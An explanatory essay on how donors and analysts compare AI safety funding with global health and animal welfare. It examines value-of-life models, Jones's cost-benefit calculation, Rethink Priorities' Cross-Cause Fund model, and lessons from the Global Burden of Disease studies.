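An analyst who counts deaths in a catastrophe and one who counts years of life can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a 50% risk is worth taking. The formula also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people, provided the survivors live for 1,400 years. Many people who would consider taking that chance would find it monstrous to accept the certain deaths.

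The choice of unit also affects which safety grants look good. About 170,000 people die every day, so if superintelligence would have saved most of them, delaying it by a year would mean tens of millions of deaths that it would have prevented. In Bostrom's models, it is often worth waiting for safety research to progress, but usually for no more than a few years unless the initial risk is very high. Grants that make AI safer without slowing it down look good in either unit, but grants that work by slowing AI down look much worse when the donor counts years of life.

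Bostrom says he has left the interests of future generations for later work. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Häggström finds this omission striking because Bostrom's earlier writing about the quadrillions of people who might live in the far future helped found longtermism.

### What people would pay for their own safety

Governments can't easily base their budgets on 10²⁴ future people. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley say the longtermist argument "overshoots" because it would justify imposing extreme sacrifices on people today for tiny reductions in existential risk, which voters would not accept. They propose ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which considers only what the present generation would pay for its own safety.

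They start with published estimates of the chance of a global catastrophe over the next century: 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 1.85% per decade. They define a global catastrophe as killing at least 5 billion people, in a population of up to 9 billion, so they put the average American's chance of dying in one during the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

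Economists use the value of a statistical life to decide how much is worth spending to reduce such a risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death among them. US government agencies use values of about $10 million when they write safety rules.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) applies this value to AI. Removing a 1% chance of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each American. That is more than annual US gross domestic product (GDP) per person, about $85,000. Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans fought it at a cost of nearly 4% of GDP, though he doesn't claim that was the right amount.

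What people would pay to remove a risk is only half of the problem, because spending may not remove much of it. Jones's model has a typical person divide their income y between consumption c and safety spending x, so as to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the benefit of consuming now, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending x, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β reduces that value because it comes later. The person should keep spending until the next dollar does as much good through safety as through consumption. Jones rearranges this condition into a product of three numbers:

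safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests 0.01 as a cautious figure and takes the risk to be 1%. If the rest of an average American's life is valued at $10 million, it is worth about 180 years of consumption. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the person should spend about 1.8% of income on safety.

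The full model allows for diminishing returns. In its baseline, extinction has a 1% chance of happening after ten years, and no amount of money can remove more than half of that risk. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
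| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from ranges he considered plausible. The average result was 8.1% of GDP a year, without counting future generations. About 65% of the runs gave at least 1%, and a third gave zero, because the risk was very low or the spending did too little. He told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't give the exact number but it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

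However, the percentages seem too high by Jones's own price for a life. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 every year for ten years costs each person about $134,000. In the baseline, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only $33,000 at $100,000 per percentage point. The likely explanation is that the March 2025 version of the model counts the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If the person pays for all ten years, the first dollar of safety spending buys about 40 cents' worth of safety in the baseline, so the best amount to spend is zero. With an initial risk of 5%, the median in Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers, the first dollar buys about $2 worth. Selfish people could therefore still have good reason to pay for AI safety, as Jones argues, but only if the risk is higher or the spending more effective than his baseline assumes.

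### Why $10 million and $5,000 can both be right

*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) summarised Jones's paper on a forum for effective altruists. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) A reader replied that charities recommended by GiveWell save a life for about $5,000, about 2,000 times less than Jones's $10 million, so the same money would save far more lives in global health.

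Health may well be the better use of a donor's money, but comparing these two figures can't establish that. The $10 million is what Americans would pay for reductions in their own risk of death, while the $5,000 is what it costs a charity to prevent somebody else's death. If a homeowner would pay $1,000 for a smoke alarm that costs $20, the gap between those amounts makes the alarm a good buy.

To compare AI safety with health, the critic needs a cost per life saved through AI safety to set against the $5,000 for health charities. Jones doesn't report one, but his baseline implies it. US GDP is about $31 trillion, so spending 15.8% of it each year for ten years comes to $49 trillion. If the resulting fall in risk of 0.33 percentage points protects all 8.2 billion people alive, it saves about 27 million expected lives at roughly $1.8 million each. Health charities would then be about 360 times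 as cost-effective, and the critic's conclusion would follow from Jones's assumptions. But $1.8 million is the average for a programme that costs more than a year's output of the US economy, and a donor's few million dollars could do far more good per dollar.

The $10 million figure helps a government decide whether to tax its citizens, or restrict what they do, to make them safer. Suppose an AI safety programme would save American lives at $1 million each. It would easily pass the government's test, because Americans value the protection at ten times its cost. A donor who cares equally about people everywhere should still turn it down, because the same $1 million would save 200 lives through health charities. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* makes this point about Shulman's version of the argument: donors should compare a grant with the best opportunities anywhere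 in the world, not with the US government's willingness to pay.

The value of a statistical life also depends on what people can afford. A family living on a few dollars a day could not pay $100,000 to remove a 1% risk of death, however much its members wanted to live. If a donor used each country's own figure to choose between grants, an American life would count for many times as much as a Congolese one. The cost per life saved avoids this because it counts every death averted equally, but it doesn't show how much a government or anyone else should spend in total.

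## Models that score malaria nets and AI policy on one scale

Rethink Priorities, which advises effective altruist donors, has built two models that compare many kinds of grant under many sets of assumptions at once, whereas the calculations so far compare two kinds under one set at a time. The first model came out in 2023. The second guides the Cross-Cause Fund, which Rethink Priorities (2026) launched in May to divide donations among global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. Staff at Rethink Priorities prefer a model to intuition because other people can see the assumptions and dispute them.

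### The 2023 model and attitudes to risk

The 2023 model was a software tool for simulating projects in different cause areas. It was part of a series of posts in which Rethink Priorities looked at alternatives to maximising expected value and asked whether donors who do maximise it must put existential risk ahead of everything else.

The tool's results depended on how many simulations the user ran. The default was 150,000, but a commenter on Rethink Priorities' post noted that the makers had said existential risk work came to dominate only after billions. If nearly all of a project's expected value lies in one outcome with a probability of one in a billion, a run of 150,000 simulations has about a 1 in 6,700 chance of including that outcome. If the run doesn't include it, the average misses nearly all of the project's value. The commenter also questioned the default horizon of 1,000 years,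 which seemed far too short for a donor who counts all future people and several times too long for the common-sense case for reducing existential risk.

Laura Duffy, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, published a study that same year on how donors' aversion to risk affects the choice between causes. Donors can be averse to risk in at least three ways. Some want above all to avoid the worst states of the world, which favours work against extinction. Others dislike spending money that makes no difference or does harm, which counts against long shots such as AI safety research. Others distrust any grant whose probabilities nobody knows, which also counts against AI safety, but much less against malaria nets.

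Duffy concluded that campaigns to free hens from cages were cost-effective under nearly every reasonable type and level of risk aversion. Existential risk work can't rank that consistently, because the first attitude raises its ranking and the other two lower it. The 2026 model lets users choose among several attitudes to risk, and their choice can change whether AI safety or health ranks higher.

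### Estimating what each fund achieves

The Cross-Cause Fund passes donations on to eight other funds. GiveWell's All Grants Fund and the Lead Exposure Action Fund work on global health. Three others work on animal welfare. Sentinel Bio works to prevent catastrophic pandemics, and Longview Philanthropy runs one fund for nuclear weapons policy and another, the Frontier AI Fund, for AI safety.

Analysts first estimate what another $1 million would achieve in each fund, in units that suit its work: years of human life, years of illness averted, one-year doublings of a person's income, or years of animal suffering averted. They sort these effects into six periods, from the next five years to everything after year 500. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, each estimate comes from thousands to millions of simulations, which give a range of possible outcomes.

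Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives some of the model's figures, from a March 2026 dataset. (The Donor Compass is an online quiz that runs the same model with a donor's own answers.) In that dataset, $1 million given to GiveWell saves 11,706 years of life in the first five years, 910 in the next five, 325 in the following ten and 65 in the rest of the century, or about 13,000 in total. At $5,000 per life, $1 million saves 200 lives, so each life would have to account for 65 years, which is plausible when most of the people saved are young children. A child saved this year will live most of those years after the first period ends, so the analysts seem to count all of a child's remaining years in the period when the child would have died.

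Some inputs are much rougher. Under a post about the fund's first grants, Rethink Priorities' Duffy explained how she had estimated the number of hens that The Humane League, an animal charity, helps per dollar. Animal Charity Evaluators, which reviews such charities, had estimated 11, with a range of 2 to 44. The charity itself reported 2. Duffy multiplied the charity's figure by between 6 and 15, because its campaigns probably also brought forward changes it had not counted. She then cut the result by 70%, because the next dollar probably does less good than past dollars did. Giving this estimate and the evaluator's equal weight, she arrived at about 10 hens per dollar, with a range of 3.6 to 29. Duffy called the 70% a rough guess, and a reader pointed out that the evaluator's estimate was also an average of past spending and probably needed a discount.

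### Defining worldviews

The next step is to define worldviews, which in this model are sets of moral weights, beliefs about the future and attitudes to risk, each complete enough to rank every fund. In May the analysts used 14 worldviews and gave each a credence, meaning a probability that it is the right one to act on.

In the worked example, one worldview gives a year of human life a weight of 1, a year of disability averted 0.8, an income doubling 0.3 and animals nothing. It also has a factor for each period, which reduces the value of later effects:

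| Period | Factor |
|---|---|
| 0–5 years | 1.00 |
| 5–10 years | 0.95 |
| 10–20 years | 0.85 |
| 20–100 years | 0.70 |
| 100–500 years | 0.50 |
| After 500 years | 0.10 |

Five of the 14 worldviews, which together hold 30% of the credence, set the last two factors to zero. Duffy called these worldviews "clueless" because people who hold them think nobody can tell what a grant will do more than 100 years from now. AI safety stands out much less under them. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions about AI risk, $1 million spent on AI safety saves an expected 82 lives among people alive today. At 40 years per life, that is about 3,300 years of life, a quarter of the figure for GiveWell.

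Each worldview also has a risk profile, a rule for turning a spread of outcomes into one number. Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* defines several. The neutral profile is ordinary expected value. The "downside critical" profile multiplies every harm by five. In Hazem's simple model of safety research that might backfire, this lowers the expected cut in risk from 8% to 4%, and to zero if the chance of harm rises from one in ten to one in six. Another profile gives benefits less weight as they get larger, and harms more weight as they get larger.

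The "upside skeptical" profile discounts the best 2.5% of outcomes. For an outcome at percentile p, between 97.5 and 99.9, the weight is

weight = e^(−(ln 100 ÷ 1.5) × (p − 97.5))

An outcome at the 98th percentile therefore gets about a fifth of its normal weight, one at the 99th gets 1%, and anything above the 99.9th gets none. The analysts then rescale the weights to average one. A donor might choose this profile because they suspect that the most spectacular results in a simulation come from mistakes in the model.

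### Scoring GiveWell and the AI fund

To score a fund, the analysts multiply each effect by the factor for its period, add up the periods, and multiply by the moral weight. For the years of life that GiveWell saves, the example worldview gives

1.0 × (11,706 × 1.00 + 910 × 0.95 + 325 × 0.85 + 65 × 0.70) ≈ 12,900

Averted illness and higher incomes bring GiveWell's total to 20,024. The table shows the scores of all five funds that work on human problems, first with the neutral profile and then with the upside-sceptical one, with everything else unchanged.

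| Fund | Neutral | Upside-sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview's nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview's AI fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead Exposure Action Fund | 18,689 | 16,994 |

With the neutral profile, the AI fund's score is more than 10²⁵ times GiveWell's. Almost all of that score comes from the period after year 500, even though the factor for that period is only 0.10. The AI fund would still outscore GiveWell with any factor above about 2 × 10⁻²⁷. Duffy confirmed in the comments on the announcement that any weight meaningfully above zero gives catastrophic-risk funds very large scores.

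The AI fund's score implies that $1 million produces about 10³¹ years of life after year 500. If future people live for 100 years each, that is roughly ten trillion times what Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate implies for the same money. The number depends heavily on the later risk of extinction. Duffy said the model largely assumes a "time of perils", in which humanity faces unusual danger now but becomes much safer if it survives. Under that assumption, preventing extinction this century secures an enormously long future.

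If the danger never passes, the expected future is much shorter. With a constant 0.1% risk of extinction each year, humanity can expect to last another 1,000 years. For a population of ten billion, that is 10¹³ years of life. If $1 million lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million, as Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions imply, it saves 100,000 years of life, about eight times as many as GiveWell would save with the same money. AI safety would still be ahead, but ordinary errors in the other inputs could erase its lead. Duffy acknowledged that the time-of-perils assumption might be wrong and that the model needs other possible paths for the risk. She said the team chose the assumption partly because it made the mathematics manageable, and partly because people who work on catastrophic risks would consider it a fair account of their field.

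The upside-sceptical profile reverses the ranking. GiveWell loses about 1% of its score because its best outcomes are not much better than its typical ones. The scores of all three catastrophic-risk funds become negative. Rethink Priorities attributes this to the model treating the most likely outcome of such funding as slightly harmful. But the profile averages all the outcomes that remain, so a small chance of making extinction more likely could make the score negative even if the most likely outcome is no effect.

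The AI fund does worst by far, averaging about −2.7 × 10³¹ without most of its best 2.5% of outcomes. Its full average is +1.1 × 10³⁰, so the discounted outcomes must contribute about +2.8 × 10³¹. The fund's score is a small difference between two huge numbers, and it would no longer be positive if the best outcomes were worth about 4% less. Sentinel Bio's score would stay positive even if its best outcomes were worth 95% less. A simulation can easily misjudge rare outcomes by more than 4%, so the March data give little reason for confidence that the AI fund's expected value is positive, even for a donor who accepts every other assumption.

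The profile also discounts the best 2.5% of outcomes but leaves the worst 2.5% at full weight. That sets a demanding standard for AI safety research, which might prevent a catastrophe or hasten one. A commenter on the announcement described an attitude to risk that discounts extreme outcomes in both directions, but none of the guide's profiles does so. Rethink Priorities says the 2.5% threshold is a judgement call and that another threshold would have produced different results.

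### Combining the worldviews

A donor unsure which of several worldviews is right needs a way to combine them. Suppose the donor has $10 million to spend and gives 20% credence to the neutral version of the example worldview and 80% to the upside-sceptical version.

The simplest method, basic worldview diversification, divides the money among the worldviews in proportion to the credence in each and spends each share on the fund that scores best under that worldview. Sentinel Bio gets $2 million and GiveWell gets $8 million. The sizes of the scores don't affect the split.

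Another method, called maximising expected choiceworthiness, averages each fund's scores across the worldviews and puts all the money into the fund with the highest average. Sentinel Bio gets the whole $10 million, because a fifth of 10³¹ is still far more than any score GiveWell can get. Critics call this kind of result fanaticism, because very large numbers let a view that the donor thinks is probably wrong determine the whole budget.

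In the sceptical version, GiveWell scores around 10⁴, but catastrophic-risk funds have enormous negative scores. Rethink Priorities cites only the scores around 10⁴ when it says the 80% credence in this version makes no practical difference here. The negative scores don't stop Sentinel Bio from winning, but they make the AI fund's average negative even if the credence in the sceptical version is only 4%. Averaging can therefore be fanatical against AI safety as well as for it.

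Nash bargaining, a method from game theory, avoids the problem of scale. In its standard form, an analyst calculates how much a proposed budget gains under each worldview compared with a fallback, raises each gain to the power of that worldview's credence, and multiplies the results. The best budget has the largest product. Making all the gains under one worldview a trillion times larger would raise every product by the same factor, so the best budget would stay the same. In the simplest case, where only one fund has value under each worldview and returns don't diminish, a worldview with 20% credence gets 20% of the money. When a fund has some value under two worldviews, bargaining can find a compromise that a simple division would miss.

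In May the analysts used up to nine such methods. Each method divides the whole budget, and the final recommendation is a weighted average of the results. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* says the team favours bargaining methods because they make it harder for one extreme view to dominate the result. The team also advises against giving any one method more than half of the weight. Averaging limits the effect of a bad method, but the final budget may be one that no single method recommends.

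The size of the budget also matters, because the model allocates money in steps and lowers a fund's score after each one to allow for diminishing returns. In another example, a risk-neutral donor with $10 million gives all of it to Sentinel Bio, while one with $100 million gives Sentinel Bio $60 million and the nuclear fund $40 million. The two funds' scores start within 1% of each other, so once Sentinel Bio's returns fall slightly, the next step's money goes to the nuclear fund. The AI fund, which gets nothing in any of the walkthrough's examples, starts with a score about a tenth as high, so it would get money only after returns at both of the others had fallen by about 90%.

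### The recommended split and the money moved

The Cross-Cause Fund's own allocation assumes a budget of $200 million, divided in steps of $2 million. Rethink Priorities last revised the allocation before the launch on 18 May 2026. One commenter put the share for animal welfare at 46%, and another said the EA Animal Welfare Fund alone received 13%. In August, a reader complained that animals got 2.5 times as much as human welfare, and that AI risk got about a third of the total, twice as much as public health.

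These figures are consistent if animal welfare gets 46%, global health about 18% and catastrophic risks about 36%, and if the biosecurity and nuclear funds are counted as AI. On a budget of $200 million, that comes to $92 million, $36 million and $72 million. The AI fund alone must get less than 36%. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* warns that the split among the catastrophic-risk funds is less certain than the rest, because it depends on how much of the total extinction risk comes from each of AI, pandemics and nuclear war.

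Even when a comparison starts with malaria nets and AI policy, most of the extra money can end up going to other causes, such as animal welfare. Rethink Priorities gives three reasons why animal welfare does well: the number of animals is vast, some campaigns help them very cheaply, and the results are easier to observe than a change in the risk of extinction. Animal funds can't use as much money well as global health funds can, which is one reason they don't get all of it.

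In May the analysts also cut the scores of every fund except the AI fund by 40%, to allow for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe or transform the world so much that the other funds' work no longer mattered. Marcus Davis, the organisation's chief executive, said he chose the figure using his own judgement and the answers of several people he had asked informally, including some at AI labs. He called it an approximation with no rigorous model behind it, and hoped to replace it with something like a formal survey.

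A weakly supported input matters less if the result hardly depends on it. Davis reported that raising the discount to 90% sent little extra money to AI and reduced the total for catastrophic risks, probably because the same discount applied to the biosecurity and nuclear funds. The March scores help explain why AI gained so little. With the neutral profile, a 90% cut lowers Sentinel Bio's score to 1.12 × 10³⁰, still slightly above the AI fund's 1.10 × 10³⁰. Under worldviews that reject long shots, cutting other funds' scores doesn't make the AI fund any more attractive.

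The fund has distributed much less than $200 million. Nenadov Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round gave out just over $700,000 and followed the recommended split. If that was the split above, about $320,000 went to animal welfare, $130,000 to global health and $250,000 to catastrophic risks.

That is 0.35% of the assumed budget and less than half of one $2 million step. Rethink Priorities justifies using the larger budget by treating each gift as part of the combined giving of a single "megadonor". This is reasonable if other donors will give enough to complete the plan. If they won't, a small fund should put more of its money where the first dollars do the most good. The organisation also holds some donations back, because the recommended amount for some funds is several times their current budget.

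### Changes since May

Rethink Priorities has since revised several parts of the method:

| Part of the model | May 2026 | Current methodology |
|---|---|---|
| Base unit | One year of human life | One human year lived with disability |
| Human lives | Years of life saved | Years saved, and separately years "enabled" for people born later |
| Time | One factor per period | Separate factors for effects that fade and for effects nobody can predict |
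| Effects of AI | A 40% discount on all non-AI funds | A separate multiplier for each fund |
| Animals | One moral weight per species | A probability that the species matters, and a weight if it does |
| Methods for combining worldviews | Up to nine | Six |

Separating lives saved from lives enabled is the most useful change for the comparison with AI. In the May version, a donor who didn't think it good to create happy people could express that view only by setting the later periods to zero, which also excluded effects on people who would exist anyway. Duffy had said that the time factors didn't distinguish this view well from scepticism about predicting the far future. A donor can now give enabled lives zero weight and still count every death in a catastrophe.

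The new time factors separate two other reasons for doubt. "Wash-out" means a grant's effects may fade, or the future may be smaller than the analysts assumed. "Cluelessness" means the analysts' guess about whether the effects are good or bad may be arbitrary. Someone could be confident that a new AI law would last 50 years but have no idea whether its effects would still be good by then.

The AI multipliers can now differ between funds, which allows for Davis's suggestion in May that biosecurity and nuclear work might need different discounts. The multipliers can also be above 1. A biosecurity project might become more valuable if AI makes pandemics easier to cause, while another project might become pointless. The analysts separately model the chance that extinction cuts a project's benefits short.

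Changing the base unit multiplies all the scores under a given worldview by the same factor, so the order of the funds under that worldview stays the same. But the factor can differ between worldviews, which affects the method that averages scores across them. Suppose, with invented weights, that a year of disability is worth 0.8 years of life under one worldview and 0.4 under another. If the analysts instead fix the year of disability at 1, a year of life becomes worth 1.25 under the first and 2.5 under the second. Scores under the second worldview have then doubled relative to those under the first, and unless the analysts correct for this, the second counts for twice as much in the average. Splitting the money between worldviews by credence avoids the problem, as does Nash bargaining.

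### The limits that the makers list

In May, Duffy said the team would soon release a detailed analysis of how much the split changes when the inputs change. Rethink Priorities still describes it as in preparation. Until it appears, outsiders can use scattered results, such as Davis's test of the AI discount, or change the inputs themselves in the Donor Compass. The team says that beliefs about animals, risk and the far future affect the split at least as much as cost-effectiveness does. If so, the split would still depend heavily on those beliefs even with better evidence about nets or AI research.

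The inputs the makers trust least include how they divide extinction risk among AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and the moral weight of invertebrates. They say that small changes in either can move a significant part of the money. The credences and the estimates of how much a project reduces extinction risk are also uncertain. Some funds publish careful, self-critical estimates and others publish very little, so the makers adjust the figures to avoid penalising the careful ones, and they admit that these adjustments are subjective. Most inputs other than the funds' effects seem to be single numbers, although the makers plan to replace more of them with ranges.

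Rethink Priorities says nobody should read the result as the right split to the nearest percent, because many nearby splits are probably just as defensible. The team publishes a single split anyway because a fund has to send each dollar somewhere. It also acknowledges leaving out some causes and simplifying some moral theories.

Two of the listed limits affect AI grants in particular. Several AI policy groups may be trying to influence the same government, and one group's blunder can hurt the others. Health programmes in different countries seldom interfere with each other this way. The model doesn't fully capture these effects, so it may overstate what several AI grants achieve together.

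The other limit is that the model treats two kinds of falling returns alike. When a fund runs out of its best projects, the next ones may be less likely to succeed or more likely to backfire. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of doing 100 units of good, for an expected value of 10. If the next project has only a 5% chance of success, its expected value is 5. If it keeps the 10% chance but adds a 5% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value is also 5. A risk-neutral donor can ignore the difference, but a donor who gives harms five times the weight of benefits would value the project with the lower chance of success at 5 and the one that could backfire at −15.

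## What the common scale brings into view

### The trade-offs in every budget

A donor who refuses to compare malaria nets with AI safety research still has to divide the money. Davis writes in *Introducing Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Prioritization Series* that "everyone is modeling, even if they think they aren't". A donor who gives nothing to AI safety acts as though the risk is small, the research is useless or future people matter little, even if they have never considered any of these.

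Rethink Priorities argues that a donor without a model has to remember moral weights, attitudes to risk and cost estimates, and apply them consistently to every option. Nobody can do this, so people go by whatever seems most important at the time and can't fully explain the result. By Rethink Priorities' count, only 2% of effective altruists' prioritisation effort in 2025 went into comparing specific programmes across causes. Most donors choose a cause first, and the causes on offer partly reflect where early effective altruists lived and what research was available to them.

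In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *What beats intuition when it comes to doing good?* (2026), Davis argues against the view that such different goods can't be compared at all. He offers an extreme choice between a 1% chance of slightly better art for billionaires and a near-certain chance of saving many children. He expects nearly everyone to choose the children, which would leave people arguing only about where to draw the line. The host, Spencer Greenberg, suggests that realistic cases might still be hard. Even if Davis is right, his example shows only that people can rank very different goods when the gap is wide, whereas a cross-cause model needs a rate of exchange.

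Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. Two people may agree that a project is a long shot when one means 1 in 100 and the other means 1 in 100,000. Rethink Priorities unintentionally provides another example in its defence of modelling. It says that when donors are allocating hundreds of millions of dollars, an improvement of even 0.001% could justify spending $1 million on a model. But 0.001% of $200 million is only $2,000. The improvement would have to be 0.5%, which is still modest if some grants do many times as much good as others. Readers can find this error because Rethink Priorities gave a figure instead of writing only "a small improvement".

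It is harder to show that explicit models lead to better decisions. Rethink Priorities says prior research has found that quantifying beliefs makes thinking significantly more accurate than relying on gut feeling, but it names no study in its answer. To test this, someone would have to compare the results of grants chosen with and without a model. That is possible for malaria grants, but funders of AI safety may never learn whether a grant prevented a catastrophe.

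Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued against relying on a single model in a 2014 GiveWell blog post. He distinguished "sequence thinking", which follows one chain of estimates to a conclusion, from "cluster thinking", which considers several lines of argument and limits the influence of each. He thought sequence thinking was better for generating and discussing ideas, because it makes assumptions explicit and lets an extreme factor carry extreme weight. But he trusted cluster thinking more for making decisions. If the extreme factor is wrong, a single chain gives extreme weight to a mistake. The bargaining methods in Rethink Priorities' model partly guard against this. Karnofsky supported his view with argument rather than a track record, so neither side has shown that its method picks better grants.

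The assumptions are visible only to people who can read the model. Rethink Priorities publishes its default inputs, but its analysts produce figures for each fund across six periods and eight attitudes to risk before applying any moral weights. The organisation tells donors that they don't need to understand the model because its experts maintain it. Donors who accept this see no more of the assumptions than if a grantmaker had used intuition, although other people can check the assumptions for them.

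Even experts need access to the inputs. In *History of global burden of disease assessment at the World Health Organization*, Mathers (2020) describes a dispute over the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health the world loses to each disease and injury. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research institute in Seattle, led the 2010 round. The World Health Organization (WHO) withdrew from that round before publication because it couldn't get full access to the data and methods. Mathers managed WHO's work on the subject at the time, so his account comes from one side of the dispute.

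### People whom death statistics miss

The first Global Burden of Disease study illustrates how a common unit can draw attention to people whom the usual statistics overlook. The World Bank commissioned it in 1992, and Chris Murray of Harvard and Alan Lopez of WHO carried it out with a network of more than 100 scientists. One of their aims was to separate estimates of a health problem's size from the claims of groups campaigning about it.

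Depression hardly appears in death statistics. In an update for 2000, analysts attributed about 12,000 deaths to it, roughly 0.02% of the world's 56 million or so annual deaths. They counted some 855,000 suicides separately, but even if depression had caused all of them, its share would have been about 1.5%.

The 1990 figures are very different because they include years lived with disability. *Burden of Depressive Disorders by Country, Sex, Age, and Year* reports that depression ranked fourth in the world, with 3.7% of all DALYs, after lower respiratory infections, diarrhoeal diseases and conditions arising around birth. *The burden of psychiatric conditions has been heavily underestimated*, a US government fact sheet, ranks depression second in rich market economies, with 6.8% of DALYs, behind ischaemic heart disease with 9.0%.

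Depression ranks so high because it is common and disabling. For the 2000 update, the analysts gave a severe episode a disability weight of 0.76 and assumed that it lasted six months, for a loss of 0.38 DALYs. About 210 such episodes add up to the same loss as the death of a child who would have lived another 80 years. Most episodes are milder, but the analysts' rates imply that well over 100 million people were depressed at any one time.

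Other choices in the 1990 study also helped depression rise in the rankings. Mathers notes that the researchers discounted future years of life and gave less weight to years lived in childhood and old age. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 80 lost years count as about 30, while an episode now counts almost in full. The child's death then equals about 80 severe episodes instead of 210.

Campaigners for mental health could use the new unit too. According to the US fact sheet, mental illness, including suicide, caused 15.4% of the disease burden in rich market economies, more than the 15.0% caused by all cancers. Without suicide, mental illness accounts for about 13%, less than cancer. The DALY therefore didn't end arguments about which category a death belongs in.

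*Burden of Depressive Disorders by Country, Sex, Age, and Year* credits the early studies with helping to make depression a priority in global health, but it comes from a later round of the same project, so it isn't an independent assessment. Funding remained short despite the greater attention. *Global, regional, and national burden of 12 mental disorders in 204 countries*, from the 2019 round, still cites a commission's call for more investment in mental health services.

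Supporters of AI safety can make a similar case. A donor who uses only death statistics treats the risk of an AI catastrophe as zero. *Measuring the Burden of Neglected Tropical Diseases* explains that the burden researchers developed methods for estimating poorly documented diseases so that nobody would implicitly count their burden as zero. Future people are even easier to overlook, since they can't vote, donate or complain. A donor who includes them in a model at least has to decide how much they count.

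Disease-burden researchers were estimating harm to people who already existed. For the 2000 update, they could use household surveys in ten countries, each covering 5,000 to 10,000 adults. Where a region had no data on depression, they borrowed figures from another region, but AI safety analysts have no comparable data to borrow.

The burden researchers also began with an estimate of all deaths in each age group. Deaths from individual causes had to fit within that total, so attributing more to one disease meant attributing fewer to others. No similar total limits claims about the future. An analyst can raise the expected number of future people from 10¹⁴ to 10²⁴, Greaves and MacAskill's restricted and main estimates, without lowering any other figure. So the common scale can correct a donor's neglect of future people, but it can also let future people outweigh everyone alive today on very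 little evidence.

The choice of unit also determines how people are counted and who is left out. The DALY counts a person with depression as a disability weight multiplied by time, which some disabled people object to. A count of lives saved leaves out people who would survive under a permanent AI-backed dictatorship, unless an analyst invents a factor to convert their loss into lives.

### Where two donors disagree

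A common unit can also help people find the source of a disagreement. Mathers reports that IHME estimated 1.24 million malaria deaths in 2010, while WHO estimated 655,000. IHME's estimate included more than 500,000 deaths among people aged five or over, and WHO's included fewer than 100,000, so that age group accounted for at least 400,000 of the 585,000 difference. A WHO expert meeting then traced the high figure for adults to how IHME interpreted verbal autopsies, which are interviews with relatives about a dead person's symptoms.

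Donors can do the same with AI safety and global health. Suppose two donors each have $1 billion and agree that health charities save a life for $5,000, so $1 billion would save 200,000 lives. With the invented inputs below, the donor who prefers AI safety expects $1 billion of AI safety work to save 2.5 million lives, 12.5 times that number. The donor who prefers health expects the same work to save 2,460 lives, about one eightieth of what health charities would save.

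The last two columns show how many lives each donor would expect AI safety work to save after adopting just one of the other's inputs.

| Input | AI donor | Health donor | AI donor's new result | Health donor's new result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | 10% | 3% | 750,000 | 8,200 |
| Share of the risk that $1 billion removes | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 25,000 | 246,000 |
| People counted | 25 billion | 8.2 billion | 820,000 | 7,500 |

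Only the second row, what the research achieves, changes either donor's choice, so the donors should be discussing that. Agreeing on the probability of catastrophe or the figure for future people would not change where either donor gives. Even if the health donor accepted the AI donor's figures for both, AI safety would save 25,000 lives, still far fewer than 200,000.

Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* recommends that a single donor run a similar test by trying the highest and lowest plausible values of an uncertain input. If the choice stays the same, the donor doesn't need to resolve that uncertainty. It also suggests that when people count only the next few generations, reducing existential risk is probably no more than ten times as cost-effective as global health. The AI donor, who counts roughly the next two centuries, is slightly more optimistic.

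Changing one input can change what the donors disagree about. If the AI donor counts 10¹⁴ people instead of 25 billion, AI safety would save 30 million lives, 150 times as many as health, even with the health donor's figures for the probability and the share of the risk removed. The donors could then agree about AI and about research and still make opposite choices because they value future people differently.

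A common scale can show where the donors disagree, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. IHME's 2010 estimate of deaths among children aged 5–14 was 57% of the United Nations figure, and later analyses of survey data produced figures much closer to the UN's. But the donors can't expect a survey to measure what share of the risk $1 billion removes. If they disagree about how to value future people, they have to rely on philosophy. Davis (2025) argues in *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments* that philosophical evidence is too weak to justify high confidence that any one cause is best.

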